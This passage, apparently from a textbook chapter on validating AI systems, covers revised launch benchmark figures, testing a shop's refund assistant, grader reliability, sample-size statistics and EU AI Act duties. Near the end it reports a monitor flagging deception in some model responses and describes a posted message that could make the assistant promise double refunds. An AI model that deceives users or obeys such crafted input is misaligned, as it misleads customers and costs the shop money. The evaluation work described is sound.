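Developers' own figures are harder to interpret, as the launch of GPT-6 Astra showed. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement from 3 September.

| OpenAI's internal hallucination test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First version, afternoon of 3 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |
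| Version archived at 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| Version online on 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

The temporary figures made the improvement look larger, a reduction of 79% instead of 66%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made corrections so that the numbers were its best estimate. Some of Anthropic's scores on a health test went up, so not all the changes to the announcement favoured OpenAI.

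A change of a few percentage points is large when the rate is 4.2%. Whether chance could explain it depends on the number of questions, which Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini was missing from OpenAI's technical documentation for the model. With 500 questions, the 95% margin of error around 4.2% would be about 1.8 points either way, and with 5,000, about 0.6. But the figures for both models fell together and then returned to exactly their original values, which looks more like a change in the test conditions than random variation.

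Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said that such changes are common just before a launch, when the model version, settings and grading may still be shifting. He would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score.

GPT-6 Astra's rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's test and 51% on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience was also 4.2%, but the two 4.2% figures are unrelated.

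## How developers validate a system before and after release

Validation means gathering evidence that a system does what its developers intend, for its intended users and inputs. A leaderboard can help a company choose a model, but it can't show whether the model will give that company's customers the right refund period. To check that, developers have to test the whole system, including its documents and instructions, on the kinds of questions customers ask.

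An imaginary online shop sells kitchenware and food and wants an assistant to answer questions about refunds. Its developers choose an existing model, let it search the shop's documents, and fine-tune it on old customer-service chats. Customers can return unopened goods within 30 days of delivery, or within 60 days if they ordered before 1 March, when the shop changed its policy. Opened food isn't refundable, and staff deal with faulty goods.

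### Writing down the intended behaviour

The developers begin with a list of situations and the right response to each, including when to abstain.

| Situation | Intended response |
|---|---|
| The policy covers the case | Give the rule and every condition that affects this customer |
| The answer depends on a missing detail, such as the order date | Ask for it |
| The policy doesn't cover the case, such as an engraved pan | Abstain and pass the customer to staff |
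| The customer states a wrong rule | Correct it, and don't give way to a bare objection |
| The goods are faulty | Pass the customer to staff |

Writing the list can expose problems that no model can fix. If two employees separately answer the same 50 questions and disagree on six, the policy is probably unclear, and the shop has to settle those six before anyone can grade an answer to them. The list also has to include the conditions an answer must mention. In the voting audit, many answers were correct but left out something like a deadline, and the assistant could likewise tell a customer that kettles are returnable without mentioning the 30-day limit.

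Some errors are worse than others. Wrongly promising a refund may cost the shop the price of the goods. Wrongly refusing one costs the customer money, and the shop may never hear about it. An unnecessary handover takes only a few minutes of an employee's time, but those minutes add up if it happens with half of 10,000 questions a month.

### Checking the documents and the fine-tuning data

If the search finds an old page with the 60-day limit, even a reliable model may repeat that limit. So someone who knows the policy checks every page the assistant can search against the current rules. Each page needs a start date and, once the shop replaces it, an end date. The developers can't delete the old policy, because it still applies to orders placed before March.

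Duplicate pages can also keep the current policy out of the search results. If the search returns five passages and the shop has five copies of its old FAQ, those copies could take all five places. The person checking also records where each page came from. Customer reviews don't belong in the collection, because a model might treat "they refunded me after three months" as a rule, and anyone can plant such a sentence.

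Developers can also usefully work in the other direction, taking a few hundred past questions and looking for the document passage that answers each one. If no passage exists, someone has to write one, or the assistant has to decline to answer.

The old chats need even more care, because fine-tuning puts their errors into the model's parameters, and nobody can delete them from there as they could delete a page. Chats from before March contain the 60-day rule. Others include exceptions, such as a manager's refund after 45 days, without labeling them as such. Employees could also see a customer's order history, so answers they based on it may teach a model without that history to guess. In Becker and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, a model trained on claims it couldn't recall almost stopped refusing. It is safer to use the chats to teach tone and format, leave the rules to retrieval, and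 include many examples where the right response is a question or a handover.

The test questions must stay out of the fine-tuning data. Customers often ask the same thing in nearly the same words, so a random split would leave near-copies in both the fine-tuning and test sets, and the test would partly measure memorisation. The developers can reduce this by fine-tuning on chats up to June, testing on chats from July, and removing close matches.

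### Building the tests

Many of the test questions should come from real customers, because employees who know the policy tend to include the details that matter when they write questions. The developers draw 300 questions at random from recent chats and add rare cases, such as a gift bought partly with a voucher. They also add deliberately flawed input, such as a message that stops halfway, a photo that failed to attach or a question about a product the shop never sold.

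*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method of designing tests that borrows from software engineering. A minimum-functionality test uses simple questions with known answers to check one ability. An invariance test changes an irrelevant part of the input and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test changes a relevant part and checks that the answer changes as expected.

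| Test | Refund question, for an order placed in June | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "My unopened kettle arrived ten days ago. Can I get a refund?" | The answer is yes, with the 30-day limit |
| Invariance | The same question with "kettle" misspelled, or with a different customer's name | The answer stays the same |
| Directional | The same question with 45 days instead of ten | The answer changes from yes to no |

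Templates produce test questions quickly. Ten products, 12 delivery times and two conditions (opened or unopened) give 240 questions. The delivery times should include the important cases of 29, 30 and 31 days. But 240 passes from one template are weaker evidence than 240 passes on unrelated questions, because a single mistake could affect most of the template's questions or none of them.

Developers can run invariance and directional tests on thousands of ungraded customer messages because these tests don't require knowing the right answer to the original question. But developers need to know which changes are irrelevant. For example, replacing "kettle" with "toaster" shouldn't affect the answer, but replacing it with "opened cheese" should.

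Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Changing a place name changed the output of Google's commercial program in 20.8% of cases. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark, but on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The programs tested are now old, but a gap that large is a good reason not to rely on a benchmark average. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

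In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced AA-Symmetry, a current example of invariance testing. It has 120 questions and 440 variations, which reorder the options, swap their labels or negate yes-or-no questions. Most of the models compared are "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of a paragraph. Clef kept the same answer across the variations on 67% of questions, Drex Max v1.1 on 91% and Mammoth 27B on 99%.

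Mammoth was consistent largely because it abstained often and with high confidence. Similarly, a refund assistant would pass every invariance test if it handed every customer to staff or always applied the old 60-day limit. The minimum-functionality and directional tests would catch both failures.

Testing whether a model will abstain requires questions where none of the suggested answers is right. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with no valid option, in arithmetic, specialist subjects and medical decisions. Post-trained models often chose an invalid option anyway, while models that had only been pretrained were better at refusing and improved with size. For the shop, a test question might be a customer asking whether the limit is 14, 60 or 90 days, when it is 30.

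If the assistant can also start a refund, the developers have to check the refunds as well as the answers, because a model can state a fact correctly and still make the wrong decision.

### Validating the grader

Two employees separately grade the first few hundred answers, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote each one, and then discuss their disagreements. This is too slow to repeat after every change, so developers often use another model as the grader. They then have to check its verdicts against the human ones. Suppose the employees have graded 400 answers, and the model's verdicts compare with theirs as follows.

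| | Grader: wrong | Grader: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees: wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Employees: right | 18 | 342 | 360 |

The grader agrees with the employees on 372 answers, or 93%. That sounds good until one notices that a grader that passed everything would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is more useful to know that the grader catches 75% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the right ones (its specificity). If it flags a share *f* of answers, the true share of wrong answers is roughly

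(*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here *f* is 12%, and the formula returns the correct 10%. If the grader flags 6% of a new version's answers, the estimate is 0.01/0.70, or 1.4%, so most of the flags would be false alarms. This estimate is fragile, because if the specificity were 94%, the grader would be expected to flag 6% of answers even if none were wrong. The sensitivity is also uncertain, because it was estimated from only 40 wrong answers and could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The developers can collect more wrong answers from weaker versions of the assistant, though these may be easier to spot.

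The grader's verdict may also depend on the wording of its instructions. Huang (2026) finds that models often contradict themselves when a yes-or-no question is reversed. For example, a grader might answer "yes" to both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?" It may favour the word "yes" or whichever option comes first, or it may have no stable verdict. Reversing the question alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Huang independently varies the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels, which gives up to eight versions of each question.

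OpenAI reported a validation of this kind in its 2025 system card for GPT-5. It gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, then checked the factual claims in their answers.

| | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims containing an error | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 22.0% | 4.8% |

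People who independently assessed the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since software can spend longer searching than a person will. But so few claims are wrong that a grader that passed everything would have agreed with people more than 75% of the time, unless the checked sample contained far more errors than ordinary answers do. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either model's rate, because the same grader assessed both.

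### How many questions are enough

Suppose the refund assistant passes all 300 random questions. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same figure.

| Random questions, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of having missed a kind of question that makes up 0.1% of traffic |
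|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

With 10,000 questions a month, a failure rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 wrong answers. The upper limit on the failure rate also rises quickly if testing finds any failures, reaching about 2.6% after three failures in 300.

The last column is the reason to sample unusual input separately. Suppose one question in a thousand involves a voucher, and the assistant gets them all wrong. There is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that none of the 300 questions is about vouchers, so the test would probably miss a problem that affects ten customers a month. The developers would need about 60,000 random questions to get 60 about vouchers. Searching the old chats for "voucher" is much easier, and they can write more questions if they don't find enough. If the assistant answers all 60 correctly,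 the upper limit on its error rate for voucher questions is about 5%.

Developers then have to weight each group by its share of traffic. If unusual questions make up 2% of traffic and fail 20% of the time, while the rest fail 0.5% of the time, the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.89%

Almost half of the failures come from that 2% of questions. If developers pooled equal numbers of questions from both groups without weighting them, they would instead estimate a failure rate of about 10%.

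All these limits assume that the test questions are a random sample of future questions. Voucher questions that employees wrote reflect what those employees thought to ask, so the 5% limit is only a rough guide for such questions.

### Setting a release threshold

The developers should set the threshold before they see any results. For this shop, it might be no false promises of a refund in 300 random questions, at least 57 correct answers out of 60 in each rare group, and no more than 15% of customers handed to staff. Without the limit on handovers, an assistant could meet the first condition by never answering.

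Developers also have to decide what counts as one test. AA-Paperclip, a new test from Artificial Analysis, has 15 questions about each of 1,500 documents, such as invoices and CVs. A model passes a document only if it gets all 15 right. Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of answers right but passed only 63% of documents. Independent errors would give the same result, since 0.97¹⁵ is about 63%. By the same calculation, a customer who needed five correct statements to return a parcel would get all five about 86% of the time.

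A passing threshold becomes less reliable when developers test several versions against it. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 random questions without a failure. If the developers try ten such versions, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If they reuse the same questions, they will gradually adapt the assistant to those questions, so they need a separate set that nobody looks at until the final check.

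### Safeguards and what they miss

*Beyond Accuracy*, a legal paper (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), reports that Sweden's data protection authority lists retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to reduce false output. These measures vary widely in how much they help.

Retrieval suits the shop because its policy is short and changes over time. But legal research tools that retrieve real cases still hallucinate, and Gemma gave far more wrong answers with insufficient documents than with none. The developers should therefore measure the search and the answer separately. If the search finds the right passage for 95% of questions and the assistant answers 98% of those correctly, it answers about 93% of all questions correctly from the right passage, and improving the search would help more than changing the model. Neither measurement would reveal an outdated page unless the graders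 checked the page itself.

Abstention thresholds pass doubtful questions to a person. As the SimpleQA experiments showed, this prevents many wrong answers but also blocks some right ones. Better calibration makes this exchange more favourable, and Artificial Analysis now includes calibration in its score for decision models. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability *p*, it scores

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

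where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 90% confidence, a right answer scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. With 60% confidence, the scores are 92 and 32. Artificial Analysis presents this as the average payoff over all possible thresholds. On AA-Paperclip, Clef passed 36% of documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision only 24%, but the two had equal scores because Celeris was better calibrated. No threshold catches an error the model makes confidently, and an answer based on a clear but outdated page is likely to be one.

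An input check examines a message before the model answers and might catch an empty attachment, an order number with a missing digit or a product that isn't in the catalogue. Such checks can work well on the fault they target. Replacing glitch tokens with ordinary ones made models much more accurate on the affected questions, while Joren and colleagues' check for insufficient documents brought a smaller gain. Neither method is designed to catch a well-written question with a false premise, such as "Since you allow 90 days, where do I send it?"

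Human reviewers also miss errors, partly because suggestions influence them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% and 19.8% of the time, respectively. Checking a refund answer is easier than reading a mammogram, so the effect may be smaller, but an employee who has just approved 200 correct answers has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Li and colleagues argue that greater accuracy can encourage people to stop checking.

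If employees review only low-confidence answers, errors in high-confidence answers reach customers unchecked. The shop should also have employees check a random sample of the answers that the assistant sent without review. Adding a few known errors to the review queue would show how many the employees catch.

### Monitoring and retesting

Test results apply to one combination of model, prompt and documents, so the developers retest whenever any of these changes, including when the model's supplier updates it. They run both versions on the same questions and compare individual answers. Suppose the old version fails 12 of 600 questions and the new one fails 10, with only three failures in common. The new version has then fixed nine questions and broken seven, which the totals would not show. Some of these differences will be due to chance, so it is worth running the questions whose results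 changed several times. When the policy changes, the developers must also update the expected answers in the tests.

After release, employees grade a random sample of real conversations. Small samples reveal only large changes. If the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a weekly sample of 100 would contain about two failures instead of one, a difference too small to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 2,300 graded conversations from before the change and another 2,300 from after. Other signals need no grading, such as the share of customers handed to staff, searches that return nothing, and customers who ask the same question twice. A sudden rise in empty searches for one product might mean that the shop started selling it before anyone wrote a page about it.

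OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also gives results from conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. A monitor that examined the models' reasoning, actions and answers flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. Both rates are far lower than in the test with deleted charts, because they measure how often deception occurs in ordinary use rather than how a model responds to a deliberately broken prompt.

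The shop should keep a record of each question, the passages the search returned, and the versions of the model, prompt and documents. If a customer reports an error, the developers can then rerun the question and change one part at a time to find the cause. The tribunal in the Air Canada case had no such record, so its decision doesn't explain what caused the chatbot's mistake. The developers also add a new test for each confirmed error.

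### Official guidance and legal duties

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Generative AI Profile*. The profile uses "confabulation" for any confidently stated false content, which is broader than either of the research uses described earlier. NIST suggests that organisations verify where training and test data came from, check the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during monitoring, and avoid judging a system by narrow or anecdotal tests. The profile sets no maximum failure rate.

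The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on data quality and accuracy, Articles 10 and 15, don't yet apply and will cover only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or denies people loans through credit scoring. An assistant that only explains a refund policy doesn't resemble any of these. If a shop used the same model to decide which customers could buy on credit, that use would probably be high-risk.

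Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the origin and cleaning of their data, look for biases and identify gaps. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also contain no errors and cover everything the intended purpose requires, but only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary on the same page, which isn't legally binding, leaves out "to the best extent possible". Hardly any large dataset could meet the standard without that qualification.

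Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, but gives no figure for "appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, they must also guard against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning after release, they must limit the risk that its biased output will influence later input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness.

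The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model will need a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access the company needs.

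The delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Some of the AI Act's other duties already apply to the refund assistant. Since 2 August 2026, its provider (the shop, if it supplies the assistant under its own name) has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) and the law firm Cobalt note that the Omnibus didn't postpone these transparency rules. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark that text in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Both the provider and the shop must support the AI literacy of staff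 who work with the system.

None of these duties requires the answers to be right. A customer who was given a wrong answer would probably have to rely on ordinary consumer, contract or negligence law, as Jake Moffatt did when he won his case against Air Canada.

### Input nobody anticipated

A random sample includes questions nobody thought of, in proportion to how often customers ask them. The 1% limit from 300 passes therefore applies to all similar traffic, including kinds of question the developers could never have listed. The assistant could still fail every time on a rare kind of question.

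The developers can also use Turing's method for missing facts to estimate what share of future questions will be of a kind not in their sample. They sort the 300 questions into kinds and count the kinds that appear exactly once. If there are 12, about 12/300, or 4%, of future questions will be of a new kind. This estimate depends on how finely they sort the questions, for example on whether vouchers and gift cards count as one kind or two. It doesn't measure how well the assistant will answer the new kinds of question.

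Both estimates fail when the traffic changes. A product recall or a delivery strike could bring hundreds of questions in a day that nobody had asked before. People who deliberately look for weaknesses are a harder problem, because the frequency of an input in past chats doesn't predict how often they will use it. A sentence that makes the assistant promise double refunds might never appear in the test sample, but customers could send it a thousand times after one of them posts it online.

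More testing can't remove this problem, but developers can also limit what the assistant is able to do, and those limits apply even to questions nobody foresaw. If only a separate program can approve a refund, and it checks the delivery date in the shop's records, a strange message to the assistant can't by itself trigger a payment outside the policy. The assistant could still make a false promise, and a court might order the shop to honour it.
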